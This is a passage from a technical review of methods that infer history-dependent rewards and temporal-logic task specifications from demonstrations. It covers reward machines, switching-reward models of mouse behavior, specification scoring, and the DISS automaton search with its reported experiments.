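Here p_r is the probability that an entry gives no reward, and p_t is the probability that it is a self-transition. The formula splits the remaining probability evenly, so each of the other rewards has probability q_r = (1 − p_r)/(G − 1) and each of the other nodes has probability q_t = (1 − p_t)/(n − 1). The experiments use p_r = 3/4 and p_t = 3/5.

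For the three-node recharging machine, i is 14 and j is 9, out of 15 entries. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, this prior gives the machine a description length of 28.4 bits, compared with 38.8 bits under a uniform prior. The preference for inactive entries therefore makes the machine about 1,350 times as probable as under the uniform prior.

### Searching for the best machine

Ramachandran and Amir averaged over many sampled rewards, but it isn't clear what the average of two machines would be, so Topper and colleagues look for a single best machine using *simulated annealing*. The search starts from a random machine and repeatedly proposes a variant in which each entry has some chance of changing. Changing only one entry at a time left the search stuck. The search always accepts a better variant and sometimes accepts a worse one, though it accepts worse ones less often as a number called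 the temperature, T, falls.

Standard annealing would raise the whole ratio of posterior probabilities to the power 1/T. Topper and colleagues do this only to the likelihood ratio, so the probability of moving from R₁ to R₂ is

min(1, [P(D | R₂)/P(D | R₁)]^(1/T) · P(R₂)/P(R₁))

They made this change because α is 50 and the recordings contain thousands of steps, which makes the likelihood ratios so extreme that the prior would hardly ever matter.

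The final choice of machine uses the same weighting, with T at its lowest value (200 for the recharging task). A machine with three times the prior probability of another can then be chosen even if the other makes the data up to 3²⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁵) times more likely, so the chosen machine may not be the most probable one under Bayes' rule. The strength of the preference for simplicity depends on T, which Topper and colleagues tune by hand.

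### Three gridworlds

They tested the method on the recharging task and on two versions of a coffee task. In the first version, the agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on decorations, and each move has a 10 percent chance of slipping sideways. In the second, weak coffee earns a reward of 1 and strong coffee earns 2. For each task, they ran the search three times, kept the best machine and trained a learner to maximize that machine's reward. The last two columns give the average true reward per episode.

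| Task | Nodes | Recorded episodes | Machines sampled per search | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 3 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Weak and strong coffee | 4 | 300 | 10,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner can do better than the expert because the expert chooses somewhat randomly, while the learner fully optimizes the inferred reward.

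The inferred machine was exactly right for the first coffee task. For the second, it had one wrong transition, which an optimal agent would never use. In the recharging task, the method missed the drying rule, so its machine rewards charging even when the robot is wet. The expert rarely charged while wet, so the recordings contained little evidence of the rule. The learner still earned a perfect score because the best route crosses no water. If the only route crossed water, a learner with this machine would have no reason to dry off before charging.

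Topper and colleagues did not compare their method with a memoryless one. They rely on *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), in which Memarian, Xu and colleagues found that memoryless methods do poorly on tasks with several stages. The method in that paper infers an automaton by asking a demonstrator which sequences of subgoals complete the task. On the most complicated tasks, such as long sequences with repeated subgoals, it succeeded at least nine times as often as a memoryless method or one with added memory bits. This shows that the right kind of memory helps a learner complete such tasks. But the method learns from the demonstrator's answers which sequences earn the reward, and someone who only observes behavior doesn't have that information.

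### Letting the number of nodes vary

In all three gridworlds, Topper and colleagues set the number of nodes to its true value. They also exclude machines with unreachable nodes, so a smaller machine can't appear in the search as a larger one with spare nodes. They therefore never compare a one-node reward with a three-node reward, and they assume that the reward has memory rather than infer it. As written, the prior can't be calculated for one node, because the formula divides by n − 1.

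They suggest *reversible-jump sampling*, which Peter Green introduced in 1995, for inferring the number of nodes. Besides changing entries, such a sampler would sometimes propose adding a node with randomly drawn entries, or deleting one. The probability of accepting a proposal would depend on the likelihood, the prior and how often the sampler proposes each move and its reverse. In a long enough run, the share of time spent on machines with n nodes approximates the posterior probability of n nodes. This share would include the Occam factor because it reflects all machines of a given size, not just the best one.

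A prior can favor small machines even if it has no explicit penalty on the number of nodes. For example, a four-node machine could send successful charges to one final node and failures to another, yet reward every history as the three-node machine does. If both sizes are equally likely in advance, the formula makes the larger machine about 600 times less probable, or about 200 times once we count the different ways to name the nodes. This is because the larger machine has five more entries, and each transition to a different node has three possible destinations instead of two.

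The sampler would also have to use the full likelihood, because raising it to the power 1/200 would distort the odds between sizes. The node format would have to change too. Each node holds only one reward per label, so a result in favor of three nodes would count only against Markovian rewards that depend on labels alone.

### Inferring how many rewards there are

Other Bayesian methods let the data determine the number of separate rewards. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) does this for trajectories recorded from several experts who may want different things, using a *Dirichlet process*, a prior that sets no upper limit on the number of rewards. The sampler repeatedly reassigns each trajectory to either an existing reward or a newly drawn one. The probability of choosing a reward is proportional to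 how well it predicts the trajectory, times a weight. The weight is the number of other trajectories assigned to that reward, or a constant c if the reward is new.

The constant c determines how strongly the prior favors few rewards. With 20 trajectories and c = 1, the prior probability that all of them share one reward is 1 in 20. With c = 5, the value used in the main experiments, that probability is 1 in 42,504, so the prior nearly rules out a single reward before any behavior is observed. The expected number of rewards at this setting is about 8.5.

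In a test with 20 trajectories and two types of expert, the sampler had found three or four types after 300 rounds, depending on c, but sorted every trajectory correctly after 500. With three types of expert, it found the right number of types but sorted the trajectories only partly correctly, with a score of 0.58 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On a different grid, the score was 0.48, and the sampler kept merging two of the types. Changing c did not help with these errors, which Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute to the experts' similar behavior.

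This method gives each trajectory a single Markovian reward, so finding several rewards shows that the experts differ, not that any of them has a reward with memory. Modeling an agent that changes goals partway through a trajectory requires a model that can switch rewards. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) note that Dirichlet processes tend to create redundant rewards and switch rapidly between them. They credit Surana and Srivastava (2014) with addressing this through a "sticky" prior, which makes an agent more likely to keep its current reward. Topper and colleagues' preference for self-transitions has a similar effect on reward machines. Because this kind of Bayesian inference takes so much computation, Zhu and colleagues instead let the researcher choose the number of rewards.

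### Switching rewards in mice

Much of this work uses recordings from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Ten thirsty mice moved freely for seven hours in a dark maze with 127 nodes, where a port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. The mice made about 2,000 navigation decisions per hour.

Zhu and colleagues assume that a mouse has several Markovian rewards, or "intentions", and switches between them at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current intention. This model predicted new behavior better than one in which the reward changes smoothly over time.

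Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, add history in two ways. The probability of switching between rewards can depend on the mouse's location, and each reward can depend on the last L locations instead of only the current one. They fitted models to 80 percent of 238 maze trajectories of 500 steps each, then compared them by held-out log-likelihood. The model with location-dependent switching and L = 2 did better than models without one or both of these features and a model with a single Markovian reward. In "explore", one of its three modes, a mouse at the water port gets a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, while a mouse arriving from elsewhere gets 0.7.

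Longer windows scored even higher, with L = 4 the highest. Ke and colleagues still present L = 2 as their main result, because it already shows the benefit of history. They also use three modes, although the score rose slightly with a fourth, which mostly split exploration into two similar rewards. These choices amount to an informal simplicity prior, applied after seeing the scores.

Recordings of mice wandering around an empty arena gave the opposite result. Models with L = 1 predicted the sequences of nine behaviors, such as grooming and sniffing, better than models with L = 2. Ke and colleagues suggest this is because they merged repeated behaviors into one step, so a step no longer represented a fixed amount of time. They also propose using such comparisons to test whether behavior depends on history.

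The hidden mode is also a kind of memory, like a reward machine's node except that it changes partly by chance. Comparing L = 1 with L = 2 is therefore not quite a test of Markovian against history-dependent rewards. Only the single-reward model is fully Markovian, and its fit in the arena was suspiciously poor. It scored −2.206, slightly below the −2.197 per step that choosing uniformly among nine behaviors would score. A Markovian reward can reproduce any memoryless policy, so a well-fitted one should have done better than chance. The low score is therefore only weak evidence that the mice's rewards have memory.

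### A network that tracks intentions

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses memory only to switch between intentions, each of which has its own Markovian reward. A recurrent neural network carries a summary of the past from step to step and gives a weight to each intention. This avoids fixing L in advance. On the 238 maze trajectories, with three intentions and five-fold cross-validation, the model had a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for the model of Ke and colleagues with L = 2.

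This comparison is probably unfair. In the maze, the network's input at each step includes the mouse's current action, and its output helps determine the probability of that same action. Suppose an agent flips a coin at each step to go north or east, and one intention always goes north while the other always goes east. A prediction made without access to the action can't score better than −0.69 on average, but a network that receives the action as input can put all its weight on the matching intention and score 0. The same problem may help explain why the score kept improving with more intentions, from −0.87 with one to −0.52 with six.

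With only one intention, the network has nothing to choose between, so this problem does not affect the score of −0.87. Ke and colleagues' model scores −0.73, and the gap corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 10³⁰ over 500 steps. The two models use different fitting methods, which could account for some of the gap, but the gap is still good evidence that a mouse's choice of next move depends on more than its position.

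Sheng and colleagues also applied their model to recordings of robot arms that people operated remotely. The score rose with every added intention up to six, the most they tried. They show results for four intentions because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more.

### Memory in the reward or in the policy

If a model with memory scores higher on held-out data, the past helps predict the agent's actions, but the agent's reward may not depend on the past. Ke and colleagues always give the reward and the policy the same window of history, so they never test a memoryless reward with a history-dependent policy.

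Likelihood alone could not settle this anyway. Suppose a policy π(a | s, u) depends on the state s and a memory u, and gives every action positive probability. If the reward is λ log π(a | s, u), then π is the unique optimal policy of the maximum-entropy planner in the augmented environment, by the same argument as for memoryless policies. Every such policy therefore has a matching history-dependent reward with the same likelihood on any recording, including held-out ones.

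*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) does something similar in practice. It first fits a policy that changes over time by imitating the animal, then calculates a changing reward from that policy. The reward may help explain the behavior, but it can't improve the fit, because the policy is already fitted.

Nicoletti and Celani (2026), in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, model behavior without rewards. Their *finite-state controller* has a few internal states, each with its own action probabilities, and it updates its internal state after each action and observation. In one test, a simulated agent added up the digits it saw and chose its next action by whether the total was odd or even. The method reproduced this behavior exactly with three internal states, one for the random first action,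 one for odd totals and one for even totals. A few states were also enough to reproduce the choices of rats and mice accurately. Nicoletti and Celani fit controllers of different sizes and look for the smallest that works, so a preference for simplicity can select a policy with memory without determining the reward.

In the arena, all the switching-reward models of Ke and colleagues predicted behavior better than two models that learn only a policy for each mode. This advantage must come from how the models were fitted to limited data, because each action in the arena leads to a known next behavior, so a policy-only model can represent any policy that a reward could produce.

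The mice's memory in the maze also has other possible explanations. One is that the port takes time to refill. If the state included a timer for this, the reward would need no memory to explain why a mouse leaves the port after a drink. Ke and colleagues suggest that longer windows may help because the mice don't know the whole maze, in which case the memory is part of what the mouse knows. Learning is another possible cause. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* that the inferred rewards of mice changed gradually as they learned a different labyrinth.

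The models also plan differently. Ke and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues compute the best policy for each mode as if the agent would stay in that mode forever. An agent with a reward machine plans across changes of node, so a wet robot goes to the brown tile because it can earn a reward at the charger afterward. A switching model would have to give the brown tile its own reward in the "wet" mode. If the robot knew the charger was gone, it would have no reason to dry off under the drying rule, but it would still go to the brown tile if it valued that tile whenever it was wet.

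## Inferring temporal-logic tasks when shorter formulas are favored

Some researchers infer a yes-or-no specification instead of a numerical reward. They usually write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), where formulas can refer to the past with "once" and "since" or to the future with "always" and "eventually". "Always p" means p holds now and at every later step, and "eventually p" means p holds now or at some later step. "Historically p", the past version of "always p", means p has held at every step so far.

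Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write the recharging robot's drying rule as

historically ((charger and once water) implies (not water since drying))

In words, whenever the robot has been at the charger after touching water, it had visited the drying tile and stayed out of the water from then on. This formula has ten symbols, but an equivalent one has only eight:

historically ((not drying since water) implies not charger)

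An observer who prefers short formulas has to search for the shortest formula for each task, or the length penalty will depend partly on how the task is written.

### Two ways to learn nothing

Suppose the observer has only successful demonstrations and picks the shortest formula that they all satisfy. The observer will always pick "true", a single symbol that every trajectory satisfies. If the observer instead ignores length and picks the task that makes the demonstrations most probable, the result is a list of the observed trajectories, and every other way of reaching the charger counts as a failure.

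Examples of failure would rule out the formula "true", which accepts them too. But a demonstrator may be unable to provide them safely. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, give the examples of spilling a drink and crashing into an obstacle. Most methods for robots therefore need another way to reject "true".

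### Comparing the demonstrator with random action

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compare the demonstrator with an agent that chooses its moves at random. Let p be the probability that the random agent satisfies a specification, and q the probability that the demonstrator does. Many distributions over trajectories have a success rate of q. The *maximum-entropy* distribution adds no other assumptions about how the demonstrator behaves, so the relative probabilities among successful trajectories are the same as for the random agent, as are those among failed ones.

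This determines the formula. Under random action, the successful trajectories have a total probability of p. For the demonstrator the total must be q, so the probability of each successful trajectory goes up by a factor of q/p. By the same reasoning, the probability of each failure changes by a factor of (1 − q)/(1 − p). If k of N demonstrations satisfy the specification, their likelihood relative to random action is

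(q/p)ᵏ · ((1 − q)/(1 − p))ᴺ⁻ᵏ

The observer estimates q as k/N. The logarithm of the score is then N times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's and the random agent's success rates. A specification and its negation would have the same score, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues exclude any specification that the demonstrator satisfies less often than the random agent.

When every demonstration succeeds, the score is (1/p)ᴺ. The formula "true" has p = 1, so its score stays at 1 however many demonstrations the observer collects. Each success multiplies the score by 2 for a task that the random agent completes half the time, and by 10 for a task that it completes a tenth of the time.

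Enough successes can outweigh a length penalty. Suppose each extra bit in a formula halves its prior probability, and that a longer formula needs ten more bits than a shorter one but has a random success rate of 0.1 rather than 0.5. Each success then multiplies the odds in favor of the longer formula by 5. Five successes multiply them by 3,125, which exceeds the penalty of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the longer formula is about 3 times as probable as the shorter one. Four successes multiply them by only 625, which leaves the shorter formula about 1.6 times as probable as the longer one.

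A mistake in the demonstrations greatly weakens the evidence for a strict formula. If one of the five demonstrations violates the longer formula but not the shorter one, the factor favoring the longer formula falls from 3,125 to about 28, and the shorter formula is much more probable.

### Why the score needs a restricted language

The score solves the problem of "true" but makes overfitting to the demonstrations worse. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if several specifications accept the same demonstrations and each is a subset of the next, the smallest one always scores highest. A list of the observed trajectories is the smallest specification that accepts them all, so no other specification can score higher.

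A length penalty helps only if the demonstrations vary. Suppose each trip has ten moves, with four options per move and no slipping, which makes about a million possible trips. Listing five different trips takes 100 bits and raises the likelihood by about 88 bits compared with "true", so the penalty outweighs the gain. But if the robot makes the same trip five times, the list has only one entry, which takes 20 bits to write and raises the likelihood by 100 bits. A drying rule with a random success rate of 0.1 would raise it by less than 17 bits, so it would score lower than the list even if it took no bits to write.

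The cause is the assumption that all successful trajectories keep the relative probabilities they have under random action. Under this assumption, a robot whose only task is to charge would wander to the charger by a different route each time. Real agents tend to repeat an efficient route, and the score counts this repetition as evidence that the task requires that route.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid the list in their experiment by choosing a language that can't express it. The robot is given the requirements to reach a charger and avoid lava, and has to infer one more from five demonstrations. The candidates come from a small hand-built grammar that applies "historically" or "once" to short conditions on the four tile colors. After the researchers removed candidates that no trajectory could satisfy, 930 remained. The prior excludes specifications on which the demonstrator does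 worse than random and is uniform over the rest, so a long formula starts with the same probability as a short one.

Calculating p is the slow part, taking 0.4 seconds per candidate on average. To avoid doing this 930 times, they first used a SAT solver to find which candidates imply which others. The search starts from the strictest candidates and moves toward weaker ones. It calculates p only when a candidate accepts more demonstrations than each of its immediate stricter neighbors, because otherwise the theorem guarantees that a stricter one scores at least as well. The search needed 172 calculations and about 95 seconds, and it found exactly the drying rule.

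This is a good result for the score, but it depended on what the demonstrations contained. Consider a stricter rule with only seven symbols:

historically (charger implies (not water since drying))

A robot following this rule must visit the drying tile before charging, even if it never got wet. If all five demonstrations had satisfied this rule, the rule would have scored at least as well as the drying rule. At least one demonstration must therefore have shown a dry robot charging without visiting the drying tile.

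The recordings of the detour include no such robot. They all satisfy the stricter rule, which is shorter than the drying rule and can't score lower. An observer using this method on them would therefore have no reason to choose the drying rule, with or without a length penalty. The original Markovian explanation, a reward for the brown tile with a penalty for doubling back, isn't a candidate because the method only compares yes-or-no conditions on the whole trip.

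### Templates and the size principle

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, restrict the language further. Every candidate is a list of clauses joined by "and", and each clause follows one of three templates:

- A constraint always holds, such as staying away from a threat.
- The agent eventually completes a subtask, if the subtask is possible.
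- The agent doesn't complete one subtask until it has completed another.

The observer knows the possible constraints and subtasks in advance, and only has to infer which clauses belong to the task.

A formula with n clauses is satisfied only when every clause is true, which is one of 2ⁿ possible combinations of true and false clauses. Shah and colleagues therefore make the likelihood of a satisfying demonstration proportional to 2ⁿ. This factor would equal 1/p in the maximum-entropy score if a random agent satisfied each clause half the time, independently of the others. The estimate is crude, since avoiding one small obstacle is much easier than completing eight subtasks, but it requires no model of the environment.

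The idea comes from the *size principle*, which Joshua Tenenbaum described in work on how people learn concepts. When two hypotheses fit the data, the more restrictive one has the higher likelihood because it spreads its probability over fewer possibilities. For example, the numbers 16, 4 and 64 are more probable as a random sample of the powers of 2 below 100 than as a random sample of the even numbers below 100.

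The size principle works against a preference for short formulas. If five demonstrations all satisfy an additional clause, including it multiplies the likelihood by 2⁵, or 32. Shah and colleagues' prior also includes each possible constraint or subtask with probability 0.8, which favors inclusion by 4 to 1. Together, these favor the longer formula by 128 to 1, and only the fixed set of possible clauses limits its length.

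They compare three priors for the order of subtasks. The first assumes a single sequence of all the subtasks. The second allows several separate sequences with no constraints between them. The third allows a branching order, in which one subtask must come before several others that can follow in any order.

The first tests used a simulated agent that visits numbered points while avoiding threats. When the agent had to visit four points in a fixed order, the size principle did better than a likelihood that depended only on whether a demonstration satisfied the formula. That likelihood gave more probability to simple formulas that specified little of the task. In a second test, three of five points had to come in a certain order. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable under both priors that allowed it.

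Shah and colleagues also recorded six people setting a dinner table a total of 71 times. The true task was to place the required pieces without reaching over a centerpiece, and to place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With the prior that allows separate sequences, the true formula was always among the top five. With the branching prior, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required placing the fork before the spoon, which people had done in all but four demonstrations. Under the settings used, one violation cancels about four successes, so the four violations could not outweigh the other 67 demonstrations.

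The same thing happened with 24 simulated air-combat exercises, although here the method was also given examples of failure. An expert judged whether each exercise had met three objectives, one of which was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The inferred formula correctly included this limit, but it also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, which often happened in successful exercises but was not part of the objective. The method still predicted the expert's judgments better than neural networks trained on the same data, scoring 0.67 to 0.88 on the three objectives, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for the networks. The networks mostly learned to predict the more common outcome. They did poorly even on the exercises they were trained on, so the small amount of data was probably not the only reason for their low scores.

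These extra requirements are demonstrators' habits that the method wrongly includes in the inferred task. More demonstrations remove such a requirement only if the demonstrators sometimes break the habit behind it. The detour is one such habit, because every recorded robot visits the drying tile.

### Penalizing the number of symbols

Other methods penalize length directly. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, score each formula on its number of symbols and on how much better the demonstrations satisfy it than random behavior does. A trajectory satisfies a formula better the fewer time steps one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy it. Formulas like "always true" gain nothing on the second score, because random behavior satisfies them too.

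Kasenberg and Scheutz score each formula's length and explanatory power separately. Their search returns every formula that no other formula beats on both, and a designer then decides how much more explanatory power justifies an extra symbol. This avoids an arbitrary weighting of length against explanatory power, but the search alone doesn't settle which formula to use.

In the first test, an agent tries to be in a good state, but each attempt succeeds only 1 percent of the time. The true task is "always good". When formulas were scored by the states the agent actually reached, "always false" was the only formula returned in 18 of 20 runs, although nothing can satisfy it. It fit almost exactly as well as the true formula and had the same length, so the length penalty could not separate them. When the scoring instead used a better model of the agent, calculating from its actions what it could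 expect to achieve, the true formula appeared in all 20 runs.

The second test involved a vacuum-cleaning robot with a limited battery. Its true task, to keep vacuuming until the room is clean, is a formula with five symbols. The method never returned this formula, because "always eventually clean" has only three symbols and fits slightly better. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the shorter formula may be the better description, since both produce the same behavior. That is reasonable for summarizing what the robot did, but the preference for shorter formulas gave the wrong answer about what the robot was trying to do. The difference would matter if something other than vacuuming could clean the room.

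Neither test shows whether a length penalty can identify tasks that depend on history. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that a Markovian reward function can represent both tasks, by rewarding the agent for being in the good state in one and for the room being clean in the other.

### Using the cost of a detour

Chou and colleagues reject "true" in a different way. They assume that the demonstrator is trying to complete the task at low cost, for example by a short path, and that its cost is within a known factor of the lowest possible. A candidate formula must then be wrong if it allows a trip whose cost is lower than the demonstrator's by more than this factor. The formula "true" allows every trip, so it is rejected whenever the demonstrator's cost exceeds that of the lowest-cost trip by more than the factor.

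The search works as follows:

1. Find a formula of the current size that accepts all the demonstrations and rejects every cheaper trip found so far.
2. Plan the cheapest trip that satisfies this formula.
3. If the trip is too cheap to be consistent with the demonstrations, add it to the list of failures and return to step 1.
4. If no formula of this size is left, allow one more symbol. Stop when a formula survives.

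The cheaper trips replace the failures that nobody wanted to demonstrate. Chou and colleagues prove that, if the planner always finds a cheaper trip when there is one and the true formula is among the candidates, the search returns the shortest formula that makes the demonstrations optimal up to the known factor. They count a repeated part of a formula only once when measuring length. A repeated efficient route is not a problem here, because a robot minimizing effort would repeat it anyway.

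Chou and colleagues compare their method with TeLEx, an earlier method that also uses only successful demonstrations. TeLEx looks for a formula that the demonstrations satisfy as tightly as possible, with little room to spare. In a simple test, a robot left the straight line to its goal to pass through a certain region, and both methods had to locate the region. TeLEx gave different answers on different runs, since many regions fit the path tightly. Chou and colleagues' method found the region's boundaries by inferring what would have made the extra distance necessary.

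The length of the detour is evidence about the recharging robot's task too. If the task were only to charge and avoid lava, the robot could have driven straight to the charger, so that task doesn't explain the detour. But "eventually drying" (visit the drying tile) would explain the extra distance, and it has only two symbols. When every recording ends at the charger, it is therefore the shortest formula that fits, even though it doesn't mention water.

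Chou and colleagues found a similar gap in one of their tests. A robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, and then a goal. In one building, the most efficient route already passed the coffee machine before the goal, so the search returned a formula that didn't require that order. In a second building, the robot had to double back to reach the coffee machine first. With one demonstration from each building, the search produced a formula that allowed any order, found a more efficient trip that satisfied it, and then returned the true formula.

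They also taught a robot arm to prepare a drink from two human demonstrations. The search produced three formulas, each stricter than the last, and the third was correct. That formula did not require passing through a region that both demonstrations passed through, partly because passing through it added no cost. Under the size principle, this coincidence would have been evidence that the region was required.

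The method needs much more background knowledge than counting symbols does. The observer must know how the agent moves and how close to optimal its behavior is, and must either know or infer its cost function. If the cost function is wrong, an ordinary preference, such as avoiding rough ground, could look like part of the task.

### Asking instead of penalizing length

Some recent methods rely less on formula length. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) assume that a task consists of subgoals, which they find by looking for situations that many demonstrations pass through. They then build an automaton that records which subgoals are complete, instead of searching over formulas. Assuming subgoals rules out the formula "true" without any penalty, but the method defines subgoals as things demonstrators often do, so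 it can again include a frequent habit in the task.

The robot can also ask the teacher for feedback. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) start with two demonstrations and the same templates and size principle as before. The robot then performs the task in a way that it currently believes has close to a 50 percent chance of being acceptable, and the teacher accepts or rejects it. In simulations with up to six queries, the inferred formulas were closer to the true task than those inferred from an equal number of demonstrations. Learning from demonstrations alone produced about as much confidence, but the results were more often wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated identical demonstrations led to confidence in formulas with too many requirements.

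Twenty-seven people also taught a robot to set a table, using two demonstrations and three queries each. The robot made no mistakes in its final test runs, although its most probable formula was exactly right for only 16 of the 27. An incorrect formula can therefore still produce correct behavior in the setting where the robot is tested.

Length has an even smaller role in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026). The learner keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that are consistent with the teacher's answers. It looks for a trajectory that only one of two formulas accepts, its current best guess or a rival, and queries the teacher on whether that trajectory is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. If no such trajectory exists, the two formulas describe the same task, and the learner drops the rival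 without a query.

The learner searches short formulas first, but this order doesn't affect which task it finally identifies if it compares all the candidates. In tests, it identified all 36 tasks. After ten initial labeled trajectories, it needed an average of 6.2 more queries when it could query any sequence of events, and 2.5 when it could query only sequences that were possible in a given environment. There were up to 5.1 million candidates. Length still limited the search, because the learner considered only formulas up to one symbol longer than the true one. An observer who doesn't know the true length would have to guess this limit.

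The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16 percent. A wrong hint can exclude the true task if the learner uses hints to remove candidates, but can only waste questions if the learner uses them just to decide which candidates to compare first. Roy and Huang suggest that a language model could translate hints into formulas, but they assume the translations are correct and don't test this step. They tested the effect of wrong hints, but the teacher in their experiments was a program that never mislabeled a trajectory.

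For the recharging robot, the observer could separate the drying rule from the shorter rules that fit the detour by asking the teacher one question, whether a robot that never touches water and drives straight to the charger has completed the task. This trip satisfies the drying rule but violates "eventually drying" and the seven-symbol rule. An observer with only the recordings can't ask, so every method that works from successful demonstrations alone must instead assume something about the language, the demonstrator or the effort the trip takes.

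## Searching over automata by description length

The formula-based method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoided overfitting by considering only 930 hand-picked candidates. Their later method, Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), considers every task that a deterministic finite automaton can express and relies on a length penalty instead. With four labels, there are already far more than 100,000 automata with at most four nodes. The first version of DISS looks for the task with the lowest *energy*:

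U(task) = size(task) + θ · h(task)

This is the two-part score described earlier. The surprise h is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the demonstrations if the agent is trying to complete this task, and θ is the weight on h.

### The length of an automaton

An automaton reads labels as a reward machine does, but it only determines at the end whether the trip succeeded, by whether it finishes in an accepting node. The recharging task takes four nodes (Dry, Wet, Charged and Failed) because success and failure can no longer share the node Over.

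In the first version, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues measure size by counting the transitions between different nodes. They count three for "reach a charger and avoid lava" and six once the drying rule is added. Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022), in *Specifications from Demonstrations*, replaces the count with a full binary code. The code states the number of nodes n, the number of labels k, the accepting nodes, and then every transition that changes the node. A label that isn't listed for a node leaves the automaton where it is, so self-transitions take no bits. If there are f accepting nodes and m listed transitions, the length is

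3 + 2bₙ + 2bₖ + (f + 1)bₙ + m(2bₙ + bₖ)

where bₙ and bₖ are log₂ n and log₂ k, rounded up. If most nodes are accepting, the code lists the others instead.

The last term usually dominates. Every node except the first must have a transition leading into it, so n is at most m + 1. For a fixed set of labels, the total length is therefore of order m log n.

With five labels, the three-transition automaton takes 38 bits and the six-transition one takes 59. All 21 extra bits come from the three added transitions. The fourth node adds none by itself, because naming one of three nodes already takes two bits, which is enough for four. A fifth node would lengthen every transition by two bits.

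### Surprise under a maximum-entropy planner

DISS calculates the surprise using the same maximum-entropy planner as Shehab and colleagues, with λ = 1 and no discounting. The robot receives a single reward ρ at the end of a successful trip and nothing for a failed one. If its moves always worked as intended, every successful trip would be e^ρ times as likely as any failed one, and all successful trips would be equally likely. The later experiments set ρ to 10, which makes this factor about 22,000. The first version instead adjusts ρ for each candidate so that the robot succeeds as close to 80 percent of the time as possible.

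Accidents also add to the surprise. In the experiments, wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32 on each move, so each recorded push adds about 3.5 to h. This amount is the same for every task, so it cancels when tasks are compared.

### The search

Computing this planner for every automaton would take too long, so DISS uses the demonstrations to decide which automata to try. It repeats the following steps:

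1. Compute the planner for the current candidate. At each point in the recordings, group together all the ways the robot could have left the recorded path, and calculate how the surprise would change if their combined value rose or fell.
2. Choose one of these points, favoring those where the effect is large. Use the planner to sample a complete trip that leaves the recording there.
3. Reverse the candidate's verdict on that trip. If the surprise would fall when the alternatives became less valuable, pick a trip that the candidate accepts and label it a failure. In the opposite case, pick one that it rejects and label it a success.
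4. Use a SAT solver to list the first 20 automata consistent with all the current labels, starting with those that have the fewest nodes and transitions. Sample one of them, with a preference for small changes from the previous candidate.
5. Accept or reject the new automaton by simulated annealing. At temperature T, the search accepts a rise of d in energy with probability exp(−d/T).

In step 1, at the first choice in a single recording, the derivative of the surprise with respect to the value of the alternatives is the probability that the robot would have taken one of them. At later points there is also an opposite effect, because better options there make the robot's earlier moves look more sensible.

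Suppose the current candidate is "reach a charger and avoid lava", and a wet robot turns away from a nearby charger toward the drying tile. The planner predicted that it would drive straight to the charger, so the turn is surprising. DISS samples a trip that goes directly from the water to the charger and labels it a failure. The current candidate accepts that trip, so the next automaton has to be different.

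These labels are guesses. The later implementation drops each label with probability 1/20 per round and regularly returns to a low-energy candidate found earlier. The acceptance test rejects few candidates at first. T falls from 101 to 1 over 100 rounds, so halfway through, the search still has an 82 percent chance of accepting a candidate that raises the energy by 10.

### Two experiments on one grid

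Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on the recharging task, using an eight-by-eight grid and a planning horizon of 15 steps. In the first experiment, DISS had to infer the whole task from two complete demonstrations. In one, a dry robot drives straight to a charger. In the other, a robot tries to move left, slips into the water, visits the drying tile and then goes to a charger. In the second experiment, they gave DISS the rules that the robot must reach a charger and avoid lava, and it had to infer the remaining rule from the second demonstration alone, cut off before the robot reached the charger.

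They compared DISS with two alternatives. One lists automata in order of size. The other is a variant of DISS that chooses the points in step 2 at random but still uses the direction of the effect to decide which labels to reverse. In the first version, DISS needed fewer than six iterations to find a probable automaton in the second experiment. The running times in seconds were:

| Experiment | DISS | Random points | Listing by size |
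|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task, two demonstrations | 542 | 764 | 617 |
| Remaining rule, one demonstration | 353 | 464 | 820 |

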